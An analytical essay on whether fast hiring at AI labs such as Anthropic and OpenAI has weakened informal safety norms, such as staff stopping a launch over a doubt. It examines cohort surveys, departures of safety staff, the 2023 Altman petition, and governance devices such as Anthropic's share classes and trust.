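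Recruits from another lab have already done almost the same job. The study of insurance workers suggests that this experience gives them useful skills but also the habits that are hardest to notice. An engineer who has helped release three models elsewhere may assume she already knows when a doubt justifies a delay. She could be more or less cautious than her new colleagues, depending on which lab she left and why.

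There seem to be no public company-wide figures on how many AI lab staff came from Google as a whole, Microsoft, trading firms or banks. Job titles at a lab also don't show which industry people learned their habits in. Anthropic, for example, has been hiring intensively for its finance department, but an accountant who joins from a software company may never have worked on a trading floor.

They do show what kind of work the recruits will do, which may matter as much. *全网吹爆Noam加盟* cites industry data, without naming the source, showing that research jobs fell from 23% of OpenAI's hiring in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024. OpenAI hired far more people in 2024, so the number of research recruits may have fallen little or even risen. But by then most recruits were joining to do other work, and someone hired into sales would seldom be there when a researcher decided whether a test result was worrying.

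### Fewer junior engineers

In October 2026 Anthropic published its most detailed account of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used personnel records, surveys, calendars and data on how employees used AI. They found that junior employees' share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of the technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

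"Junior" here means job level, not tenure. A senior engineer in her first week is still a newcomer, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't mean that veterans have fewer people to teach. The number of junior employees has probably grown too. The study reports that technical staff fell from 61% of the company to 56%. Combining these shares with the headcounts in the prospectus gives about 120 junior technical employees at the end of 2024 and 415 in September 2026, though these are rough estimates because the dates don't match exactly.

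The researchers link the change to AI. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI, but most managers in both groups did not. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had become rich and famous enough to attract experienced people who would have turned it down in 2023.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian report that researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the company sold shares. Anthropic sells AI agents, so it has an obvious interest in showing how much they can do. This is a good reason to be cautious about the study's explanation of why junior hiring fell, but less of a reason to doubt the fall itself, which is based on simple counts of employees.

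Experienced recruits should need less technical help, which leaves veterans more time to explain everything else. They also have more to unlearn, since someone with ten years' experience may have seen fifty launches elsewhere. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Intuition about when a product is ready is one thing people learn from earlier employers.

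According to Wilmers and colleagues, hiring managers now place more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise. This change could strengthen or weaken the norm about launches. A recruit with good judgment may recognize a worrying result without help, but an autonomous one may also decide on her own that it doesn't matter.

Hiring fewer junior people could also leave a company with too few veterans to teach its norms later. Someone who joins early in her career and stays for ten years may have learned almost all of her professional habits there. If Anthropic hires few such people now, more of its veterans in the 2030s will have learned to launch products somewhere else.

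### When agents outnumber colleagues

The same study found that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing software. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

To get the ratio, Wilmers and colleagues compared a 40-hour week for each employee with the running time of the sessions employees directed. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, which implies that shorter waits counted as work. But according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own. The six-to-one ratio therefore measures how much AI people were using, and doesn't mean that agents did six sevenths of the company's work.

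For newcomers, the important effect of agents is on their contact with veterans. Routine work used to give recruits a reason to sit with experienced colleagues, who could mention in passing how they had handled an odd result. If an agent does that work, a recruit may finish it faster and learn nothing about her colleagues. Engineers at Anthropic raised a similar concern in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth. Anthropic reported that some worried about losing deeper technical competence, and Entrepreneur's account of the findings also lists reduced collaboration between people.

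Agents could instead free veterans to teach, but the 2026 study suggests that much of the time goes to other work. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One employee, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." A veteran in that position may put off answering a recruit's question about an old launch.

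The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and for technical staff who don't manage anyone the increase was 16%. Some of this came from the company's growth. Recruits can learn norms well from meetings if they see someone raise a doubt and how the others react, but they would learn much less from a meeting about dividing up tasks.

Employees with at least a year at the company were also 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. These moves could put experienced people on teams that would otherwise have none. But a veteran who has just moved may know how the company generally treats doubts without knowing which results should worry the new team. Company-wide tenure therefore overstates how much experience some teams can pass on.

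Agents have also changed where people discuss their work. The study describes private work, such as unrecorded meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace," because agents have no access to it. Newcomers benefit from open discussion, since they can read how colleagues argued about a launch that took place before they arrived. But an engineer who might once have shared a half-formed doubt privately with a trusted colleague may hesitate to write it where the whole company and its agents can read it.

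## Whether new cohorts have changed norms at AI labs

Several people who left Anthropic or OpenAI have said publicly that these labs aren't careful enough. Both labs have hired most of their staff within the past few years, and these recruits could have changed the norms. So could a lab's leaders, finances or rivals, which affect veterans too. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to know when each employee joined and what employees expected of each other, both now and in earlier years. Neither lab appears to have published such data.

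### What would count as evidence

Suppose a lab asks its staff in 2024 whether they would stop a launch over a half-formed doubt. Among those who joined in 2022, 70% say yes, compared with 60% of the 2023 cohort and 50% of the 2024 cohort. People may become more willing as they learn that colleagues will support them, or each cohort may have arrived less willing than the one before. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because the people who joined earlier have also worked there longer.

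The lab then repeats the survey in 2025 and 2026.

| Joined in | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2023 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2025 | – | 40% | 40% |
| 2026 | – | – | 30% |

Two explanations fit these numbers equally well. One is a cohort effect, since no cohort changes its answer and each new one starts lower. The other is that each year of service could make people 10 points more willing to stop a launch, while each calendar year makes everyone 10 points less willing, for example because rivals are releasing products faster. The two changes cancel out for people already at the lab, but new recruits have no service to offset the general decline, so they start lower every year.

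A change that affects everyone at the same time, like this decline, is a period effect. With T for tenure, C for the year of joining and P for the year of the survey, the share who say yes is:

share = a + αT + βC + γP

Since P always equals C + T, adding the same number to α and β and subtracting it from γ leaves every prediction unchanged. In the table's first explanation, β is −10 and α and γ are zero. In the second, α is 10, β is zero and γ is −10. Any mixture of the two fits the data equally well, and further surveys could not distinguish between them.

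The researcher therefore has to make an assumption that the surveys can't confirm, and a plausible one is that people learn a norm within their first two or three years. Any later change in a cohort's answers would then be a period effect. The 2022 cohort gave the same answers in 2025 and 2026, so on this assumption there was no period effect and the cohort explanation is right. But few people at a fast-growing lab have been there long enough for this test. By the earlier estimate, only about 4% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there since late 2023.

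Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. Suppose a lab begins to recruit heavily from one large company in March, and people who joined in April are much less willing to stop a launch than people who joined in February. The two groups have almost the same tenure and answer the survey on the same day, so neither tenure nor a period effect can explain the gap.

Departures can also distort the results. Suppose 100 people join in 2022, 60 of whom would stop a launch over a doubt, and 40 of the 100 leave over the next four years. Nobody changes their mind. If only ten of those 60 leave, the cohort's figure rises from 60% to 83%, which looks like learning. If 30 of them leave, it falls to 50%, which looks like a weakening norm. If the lab had asked everyone soon after they joined, it could avoid this mistake by comparing the later answers of those who stayed with their own earlier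 ones.

### Tracking newcomers through their email

Surveys also depend on what people are willing to admit to their employer. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Sameer Srivastava, Amir Goldberg and colleagues (2018) instead measured cultural fit from the language of email. They analyzed 10.24 million internal messages from a mid-sized technology firm, using a standard dictionary that sorts words into categories such as swearing, negation and certainty. For each employee in each month, they compared the mix of categories in the messages the employee sent with the mix in those the employee received. They treated a closer match as better cultural fit.

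The firm was less likely to dismiss people who quickly adapted to their colleagues' language, but these people were no less likely to quit. People who had fitted in well often resigned after their language began to drift from their colleagues'. Either they or their colleagues could have changed. If recruits were replacing a lab's norms, its veterans might show the same drift before they resigned.

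The method is useful for studying cohorts because it follows everyone from the first month, including people who later leave, and doesn't rely on people's memories of how things used to be. But it doesn't remove the tie between tenure, joining date and calendar year.

Comparing people's language with that of whoever writes to them could mislead at a fast-growing lab. Suppose tentative words such as "perhaps" make up 4% of what veterans write and 2% of what recruits write. If 10% of the messages a recruit receives come from other newcomers, tentative words make up 3.8% of her incoming mail, and she stands out. If 70% do, the figure is 2.6%, and she seems to fit in fairly well without having changed at all. A lab could therefore find that its recruits were adapting faster than ever while their way of writing was replacing the veterans'. Comparing recruits with veterans' messages from an earlier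 year would avoid this.

Language is also only a rough guide to norms. A recruit may pick up her colleagues' tone within weeks and still disagree with them about when to stop a launch. And if AI systems draft many of the messages, employees' language may become more alike even if their views don't.

### What former and current staff say about Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) contains the most direct claim that growth has changed a lab. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees had come from the AI safety community, and many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to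 its vision of AI systems that "put safety and humans at the center."

The change in recruits' backgrounds makes a cohort effect plausible. The AI safety community was probably too small to supply more than 5,000 employees, so many later recruits must have had other backgrounds. But this doesn't show that they behave differently when they have doubts about a launch. Five people are also a tiny sample. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but some left because they were unhappy, and people who think the company is as careful as ever have less reason to talk to a journalist.

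Evidence of earlier norms is also thin. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working there from October 2022 to May 2023, when the company had roughly a hundred employees. A recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. That would have given a recruit a strong hint about what his future colleagues admired.

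Vendrov warns that his account is one junior employee's memories of a short period, and that he wrote very little down. He also favored emotionally intense moments, partly because describing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Ordinary decisions about whether to delay something would be better evidence of a norm, but they are harder to remember and more likely to be confidential.

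Anthropic's leaders and critics largely agree that the company began with a focus on safety, but they disagree about whether it has lasted. At the company's stock market debut, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been there from the beginning, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A survey of staff by joining date would be better evidence of whether that focus has lasted than either side's recollections.

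### Fears at both labs

According to more than two dozen sources in Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is some of the strongest recent evidence of concern among staff, and it doesn't suggest that they have become careless.

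OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

These employees complained about executives. If impatient recruits had replaced the old norm, we would expect veterans to complain about their new colleagues. Anthropic's chief executive and president are both founders, so they have been there longer than almost all of their employees. The complaints are consistent with a lab where many staff still think they should be careful but doubt that their leaders will listen.

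The journalist's two dozen sources don't rule out a cohort effect, however. They can't show how common a view is among thousands of people, and the most worried employees may all have joined early. The sources may also have talked to a journalist because they no longer expected a good reaction from their colleagues. The norm of raising doubts at work could therefore have weakened even while doubts grew.

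### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left in October 2026, after three and a half years. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

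Robinson argued in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," but that the inevitable failures become more serious as the technology becomes more capable (summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next." He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.

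Robinson saw many launches up close and his criticism is serious, but he doesn't claim that recruits changed OpenAI. He must have joined around the spring of 2023, so he didn't see how staff behaved before then. A company that has thrived by trial and error has presumably worked that way for a long time. If that habit has become more dangerous because the models are more powerful, the problem is that the norm didn't change when it should have.

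OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures may well reduce the danger, but most of them concern procedures, whereas Robinson's complaint was about culture.

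Constantin notes that OpenAI had also just shelved the launch of a new model that failed its safety tests, which shows that the company will stop a launch in some circumstances. But an employee who can point to a failed test is in a much stronger position to object than one with a half-formed doubt, so the case is better evidence about OpenAI's formal rules than about its informal norms.

### The petition to reinstate Sam Altman

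The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 allows a rough comparison of cohorts. Within days, almost all of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Many observers saw the dispute as a contest between caution and commerce. That view might suggest that recruits drawn by ChatGPT's success had outnumbered longer-serving, more cautious staff.

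The numbers don't support this. OpenAI had 770 employees, up from 375 in February, according to The Information, so at least 395 of them (51%) had joined since then. Press reports put the final number of signatures at about 738, which leaves about 32 people who didn't sign. If none of the earlier staff had left and all 32 non-signers were among them, about 343 of those 375 (91%) still signed.

Some of the earlier staff must have left by November, which lowers that minimum slightly. At a loss of 18% a year, roughly what OpenAI's retention figures imply, about 323 would have remained, and at least 90% of them would have signed. The total headcount matters more. If OpenAI had 800 employees, 62 didn't sign, and the minimum for the earlier staff falls to 83%, assuming none had left.

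Given the reported counts, the share who signed can't have differed between earlier and later staff by more than about nine percentage points. But the share could have been much lower in a smaller group. If all 32 employees who didn't sign were among the hundred longest-serving, only 68% of that group signed. The petition therefore can't show that the most experienced staff, or the safety researchers, agreed with everyone else.

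A signature is also weak evidence of what someone believed. The letter had about 500 names when it became public, so a couple of hundred people signed after they could see that most of their colleagues had. Employees had jobs and stock to protect, and some may have objected to how the board acted rather than to its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had been on the board that removed Altman. A signer could want Altman back and still be willing to stop a launch.

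Agreement between cohorts doesn't prove that newcomers had no influence. If OpenAI's recruits had already converted the earlier staff, as the confederates converted others in the naming experiment, both groups would have signed at similar rates. That seems unlikely in nine months, and a crisis that affected everyone at once is a simpler explanation. Ruling out conversion would require knowing what the earlier staff thought before the recruits arrived.

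### Other explanations

At least five other explanations could account for less careful conduct at a lab. The table compares each one's predictions with those of a cohort effect.

| Explanation | Whose conduct changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort effect | People who joined after a certain time, and then perhaps those they influence | As they arrive |
| Leaders' decisions | Everyone the decision affects, whenever they joined | Soon after the decision |
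| Stock wealth | People with the most stock at stake | Around share sales and a stock market listing |
| Revenue targets | Teams that have targets | When the targets change |
| Competition | Staff at all competing labs, including slow-growing ones | When a rival gets ahead |
| Departing veterans | Teams that lost veterans, even if they hired nobody | After the departures |

Several people who left OpenAI blamed its leaders' decisions. When Jan Leike, who had led its work on aligning future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team he led with Sutskever, but it dissolved the team after he resigned.

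A leader can change what a company does without changing its norms. Engineers may still believe they ought to stop a launch they have doubts about, even as executives overrule them more often. If this continued, the engineers would probably stop trying, and recruits who had never seen a launch stopped over doubts would learn that nobody expects it to happen. A researcher could distinguish the early stage of this process from a cohort effect by asking staff what they ought to do when they doubt a launch and what would happen if they did it. If leaders are the cause, veterans and recruits should both say that they ought to stop the launch and that executives would overrule them.

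The effect of stock is harder to separate from that of joining date, because early employees usually received their shares at lower prices. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo expected the listing to make many of its employees millionaires, if not billionaires (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). If money explains employees' attitudes to delay, two people who joined on the same day with very different holdings should disagree, and their views should change when they sell. Employees who pledged to donate most of their equity would make a useful comparison because they have less of their own money at stake, but they probably had unusual values to begin with.

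Commercial pressure has grown along with the workforce. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144% in the second, to $11.6 billion, before growth slowed to 45% in the third. If revenue growth, rather than the arrival of recruits, had made staff less careful, veterans on product teams should have changed along with the recruits beside them, while recruits on teams without targets should have changed little.

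Two resignations in February 2026 fit this explanation better than a cohort effect. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic after writing that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most," and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Hitzig compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. Her complaint concerned a business decision, not the many engineers OpenAI has hired from Facebook's owner, Meta, and any company that relies on advertising has an incentive to behave as Facebook did.

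Competition would explain why similar complaints come from both labs. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," as Mills reports, and Amodei and Altman have both backed a plan for the industry to slow down. But lab leaders have an interest in blaming a race, because that makes their own choices look unavoidable. A better test would be a lab that faced the same rivals but grew slowly. If its staff became less careful too, hiring couldn't be the main cause. The biggest labs have all been growing fast, so comparing slow-growing and fast-growing departments within one lab may be more practical, although departments differ in how much competition affects them.

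The departure of safety-minded veterans is the best documented of these explanations. By August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had said that resignations had decimated the group working on the dangers of highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, besides Leike and Sutskever. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for such systems, left that October, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later, according to Gizmodo. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and been head of safety systems since 2024, left after them, The Next Web reports.

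Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had been at OpenAI for almost three and a half years, said Brundage's exit prompted her own, according to Futurism. She also wrote that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her. One departure seems to have led to another, which resembles the contagion that Hancock and colleagues found in their review of turnover.

The departure of ten people from a company of 1,000 would barely change the average in a staff survey. But those ten may have included many of the people colleagues would have asked about a worrying test result. To separate the effect of departures from a cohort effect, a researcher could look for teams that lost such a person and hired nobody. If those teams became less willing to delay a launch, departures alone can weaken a norm. A decline mainly in teams that kept their veterans and added many recruits would be much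 better evidence for a cohort effect.

These explanations can also work together. Rising revenue pays for more hiring, leaders decide whom to hire, and recruits are more likely to set a team's norm after its veterans have left. Suppose executives decide to release products faster and then recruit people who like to work that way. A survey would show a true cohort effect, since the recruits would differ from how veterans were at the same tenure, but the effect would have begun with the executives' decision.

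## What AI labs do to pass on their norms, and how well it can work

A lab that wants to keep a norm while it grows can hire people who already hold it, put more effort into teaching it, hire more slowly, keep its veterans, or write the norm down so that less depends on what colleagues expect. Anthropic has tried each of these to some degree. Much of what outsiders know about its methods comes from Dario Amodei, who described several of them in the year the company went public and had good reason to make them sound effective. OpenAI and Google DeepMind presumably screen recruits and address their staff too, and their efforts would have most of the same strengths and weaknesses.

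### Choosing recruits

Shortly before the share sale, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan, that Anthropic turns down technically brilliant candidates who wouldn't fit the team. He said it prefers people with low egos who work well with others and care about the public good, according to Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026).

Chatman's study of auditors gives some support for hiring this way, since recruits whose values matched their firm's adjusted faster and stayed longer. Selection matters more at a fast-growing firm. In the earlier illustrative equation, with s at 1 and 10% exits, a firm that triples every year eventually gains 55% of any improvement in recruits' adherence in its own average, compared with 22% for a firm that grows by 20% a year.

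But a person can meet all of Amodei's criteria and still not hold the norm about launches. Someone with a low ego who works well with others may be especially unwilling to hold up seven colleagues the night before a launch. Caring about the public good would make her more willing, but in an hour's interview it is much easier to judge whether a candidate is pleasant than what she would do under pressure.

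Candidates can also learn what interviewers want to hear. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, mentions an August Axios report that Anthropic had begun asking candidates a blunt question about money. The company has good reason to ask, since the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the share offering, but anyone who wants to join for the money will know not to say so.

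A made-up example shows how much it could matter if applicants learn a lab's interview questions. Say 40% of applicants are cautious, meaning they would really stop a launch over a half-formed doubt. The interview passes 80% of them and 30% of the others, so 64% of the recruits are cautious. Once the questions are well known, 60% of the others pass, and only 47% of the recruits are cautious, which is little better than the 40% the lab would get by picking applicants at random. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any comparison of candidates' interview results with what they did later.

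Amodei also tries to change rival companies through some of his new hires. When a candidate accepts because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He said in 2024 that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. This account of the effect on rivals comes from Amodei himself.

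Amodei's request might also affect the recruits themselves, because people who have explained a choice to others may find it harder to abandon their reason for it. The closest test is Wipro's hour-long session about the company, in which agents wrote down what made them proud to join. It didn't significantly reduce turnover, though a message to a rival is a more public commitment than a note written in training. But the request reaches only people who had another offer and came because of the practice, and these recruits need the least persuading.

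### What a chief executive can teach

In February 2026 Amodei said he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. By November he put the figure at 40% to 50%, but that included finding talent, so it doesn't show that he was spending more time on culture. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour, with a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Between talks he answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel.

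He could no longer do much of this one on one. If he works 50 hours a week and spends 40% of them on culture, he has about 1,000 hours a year for it. That would have been about four and a half hours for each of the roughly 220 people who joined in 2023 and were still there at year's end, but it is about 16 minutes for each of the roughly 3,700 newcomers of September 2026. A talk takes an hour however many people listen, so it is one of the few kinds of teaching that newcomers don't get less of when a firm hires fast.

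It is much less clear whether such talks change what people expect of each other. Lawrence and Tolbert's work on careers suggests that employees give more weight to who gets promoted than to what leaders say about it. If Amodei praises caution but the next three promotions go to people who launched on time, recruits will probably learn that launching on time matters more.

A talk to the whole company has one advantage over a course for recruits. If Amodei tells everyone about an engineer who stopped a launch, veterans know that the recruits have heard the story. In the games that McCarter and Sheremeta ran, groups with newcomers did best when the new and old members knew how each other had played before, though the benefit was small and uncertain. However, not everyone attends the talk. Amodei says "a large fraction" of the company does, and people rushing to finish a product may be the most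 likely to miss it.

Employees may learn more from the Slack channel than from the talks, because they can see how Amodei reacts when someone disagrees with him. In a large firm few people see any one event, which is partly why norms change slowly there, but thousands can read a Slack reply. An irritable answer to a question about a launch would spread just as widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to that of Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm whose founder, Ray Dalio, encouraged employees to criticize even its senior members. Some critics think that approach could make people more guarded.

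Amodei believes the company has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect," of holding together and making everyone feel the mission. But he is judging his own work, and employees who don't feel the mission are least likely to admit it to him. Even if he is right, an engineer with a doubt has to raise it with her manager rather than with him. If that manager joined eight months ago from a company that launched first and fixed things later, a dismissive reaction can undo much of the effect of Amodei's talks.

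### Hiring more slowly

Weber's experiments give some evidence that a group is more likely to keep a demanding standard if it grows slowly. Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had slowed its hiring to protect quality, but the company then grew more than fivefold in 21 months.

A lab can reduce its share of newcomers without hiring fewer people, though. If Anthropic loses 10% of its 5,300 employees by September 2027 and hires about 3,700 more, as many newcomers as it had a year earlier, it will have nearly 8,500 employees. Newcomers will then make up 44% of the staff instead of 70%, because the same number of recruits will be joining a much bigger company. It could hire almost 4,800 people before newcomers outnumbered veterans.

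These figures make the company look somewhat better than it would be. Seven in ten of its veterans in September 2027 would have joined in the two years before, when newcomers outnumbered everyone else. They would have had more time to learn the norm but might not have had anyone to learn it from. A steady intake would help more in its second and third years, because the people teaching the norm by then would have learned it in calmer conditions.

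A lab that slows its hiring could fall behind its rivals. According to Fore, Amodei says Anthropic has already given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Slower hiring would be a similar sacrifice, and outsiders could verify it from the headcount.

### Keeping veterans while the firm changes

Companies usually keep experienced people by giving them more stock, but that works less well once they are rich. Fore cites an estimate that 598 of Anthropic's employees, not counting the founders, had stakes worth over $100 million after the offering. If they were all among the roughly 780 remaining employees who joined before 2025, three quarters of that group would have little financial reason to keep working. They may well stay anyway because they like the job or believe in it, but then keeping them depends on whether the job and the company remain what they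 signed up for.

*Labor Pains*, the study by Baron and colleagues of young technology firms in Silicon Valley, is about what happens when a company doesn't remain the same. The researchers asked founders whether they had had an organizational model in mind when they started, and asked current chief executives the same about the present. The answers differed in three respects:

| What the researchers compared | Answers |
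|---|---|
| What ties people to the firm | A family-like bond, interesting work, or money |
| What keeps their work in line | Colleagues and culture, professional standards, formal procedures, or the boss's direct oversight |
| What the firm hires for | Skills for the task at hand, long-term potential, or fit with its values |

The most common model among founders combined interesting work, control by colleagues and hiring for specific skills. Another, which the researchers call the commitment model, also used control by colleagues but combined it with a family-like bond and hiring for fit. Amodei's account of Anthropic sounds most like this model.

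Baron and colleagues then compared yearly turnover at more than 100 firms between 1991 and 1995. Firms that had changed their model lost more people, and the higher turnover hurt their later revenue growth. The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, so the researchers think the main cause was "old guard disenchantment." A new model can make people's skills and routines obsolete, shift status from one group to another, and break unwritten promises.

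The commitment model relies on colleagues to keep each other in line, which works badly when a lab grows so fast that most of them are new. The lab can respond by relying more on formal procedures. But if veterans see this as a change of model, some of the people who know the old norm best will leave, and the lab will need the procedures even more.

The study covered changes to the whole basis of employment, so it doesn't show that a much smaller change, such as adding a checklist before launches, has this effect. The typical firm was also only six years old and far smaller than Anthropic is now. Where a new chief executive had replaced the founder, part of the measured change may have come from two people describing the same firm differently. A firm's troubles may also cause both the change in its employment model and the departures.

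Having veterans write the procedures might reduce the risk. In Choi and Levine's experiment, teams were slower to give up a strategy they had chosen than one the experimenters had assigned. Veterans who helped write a launch rule should be less likely to see it as a sign that the company no longer trusts them, and more likely to explain it to recruits.

### Writing the norm down

A written rule survives after everyone who wrote it has left. Anthropic's legal charter, for example, has stated a public purpose since 2021. The first version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity," and Willison (2026) found that every later version up to 2024 used an updated wording. The 2026 prospectus gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity." In that time, the company grew from a small group of founders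 and researchers to more than 5,000 people.

In 2026 Anthropic dropped a more specific promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models. It had pledged not to continue training AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company gave competitive pressure and a lack of regulation as its reasons, neither of which involves newcomers. A firm's leaders can abandon a written rule in a day by amending the text, which they can't do with an informal norm.

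The purpose in the charter may have lasted partly because it is broad. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can appeal to the long-term benefit of humanity, and so can a colleague who thinks the product will cure diseases. The scaling pledge could have stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do, so there was more pressure to remove it. Two examples from one company can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a rule's survival is weak evidence that people follow it.

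Procedures like those OpenAI has promised its critics work best when a test gives a clear result. If a rule forbids a launch above a certain failure rate, somebody has to run the test honestly and somebody has to enforce the result, but nobody has to be brave. This kind of rule can't cover a half-formed doubt, because there is no way to set a threshold for one.

A lab could instead write a rule that lets any member of a launch team who has a doubt impose a two-day delay without having to prove anything. The norm would then need only one willing person rather than majority support. If each of eight team members notices an odd result and has an independent 20% chance of using the rule, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. If only two people notice it, the chance falls to 36%.

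In practice the chances aren't independent, because everyone on a team sees how the last person to use the rule was treated. If her colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings, everyone's chance of using the rule may drop to almost nothing, even though it is still in the handbook. The rule therefore depends on an informal norm too, but a less demanding one. Colleagues must not punish her for raising a doubt, but they don't have to share it or admire her for raising it.

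A lab with such a rule could also log each delay and the joining date of whoever imposed it, then check whether newer cohorts use the rule less than earlier cohorts did at the same tenure. It would need to know how many launches each cohort had worked on, and a low number of delays could mean either that people were afraid to use the rule or that there were few problems. Even so, a record of what people did is better than a survey of what they say they would do.

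### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has also tried to protect its purpose by deciding who can vote on what. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), this vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Before the IPO, common shareholders elected two of those three directors and preferred shareholders elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

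This arrangement protects the founders' power from new shareholders and new employees. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F share, which lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. The founders could therefore keep controlling that vote after nearly all of their original hires had left. This keeps authority with people who knew the early norms, but it doesn't oblige them to follow those norms, and they were in charge when the company dropped its scaling pledge.

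The trust is independent of the workforce, but it doesn't preserve institutional experience. Existing trustees choose new ones for renewable one-year terms. When Lichtenberg wrote in October 2026, one of the five seats was empty and two of the four trustees were also newcomers, having joined since June. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus rules out any role for the trust in daily management. Trustees can replace directors if they learn that engineers have stopped raising doubts, but they depend on others to tell them.

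On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic announces a separate Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on "certain limited matters." The cover doesn't list those matters or give the number of votes per employee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

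When newcomers are a majority of employees, whether they also hold a majority of these votes depends on how Anthropic allots them. The table shows some possible rules, assuming that the company has tripled steadily and loses 10% of its staff a year, so that 70% of employees are newcomers.

| Possible rule | Newcomers' share of Class E votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per employee | 70% |
| Votes in proportion to stock, if the average veteran has five times as much as the average newcomer | 32% |
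| Votes in proportion to length of service | 34% |
| One vote per employee after a year of service | 0% |

Newcomers would have a majority unless the average veteran had more than 2.3 times as many votes as the average newcomer. A rule based on stock could easily produce that ratio, since early employees received their shares when they were cheap.

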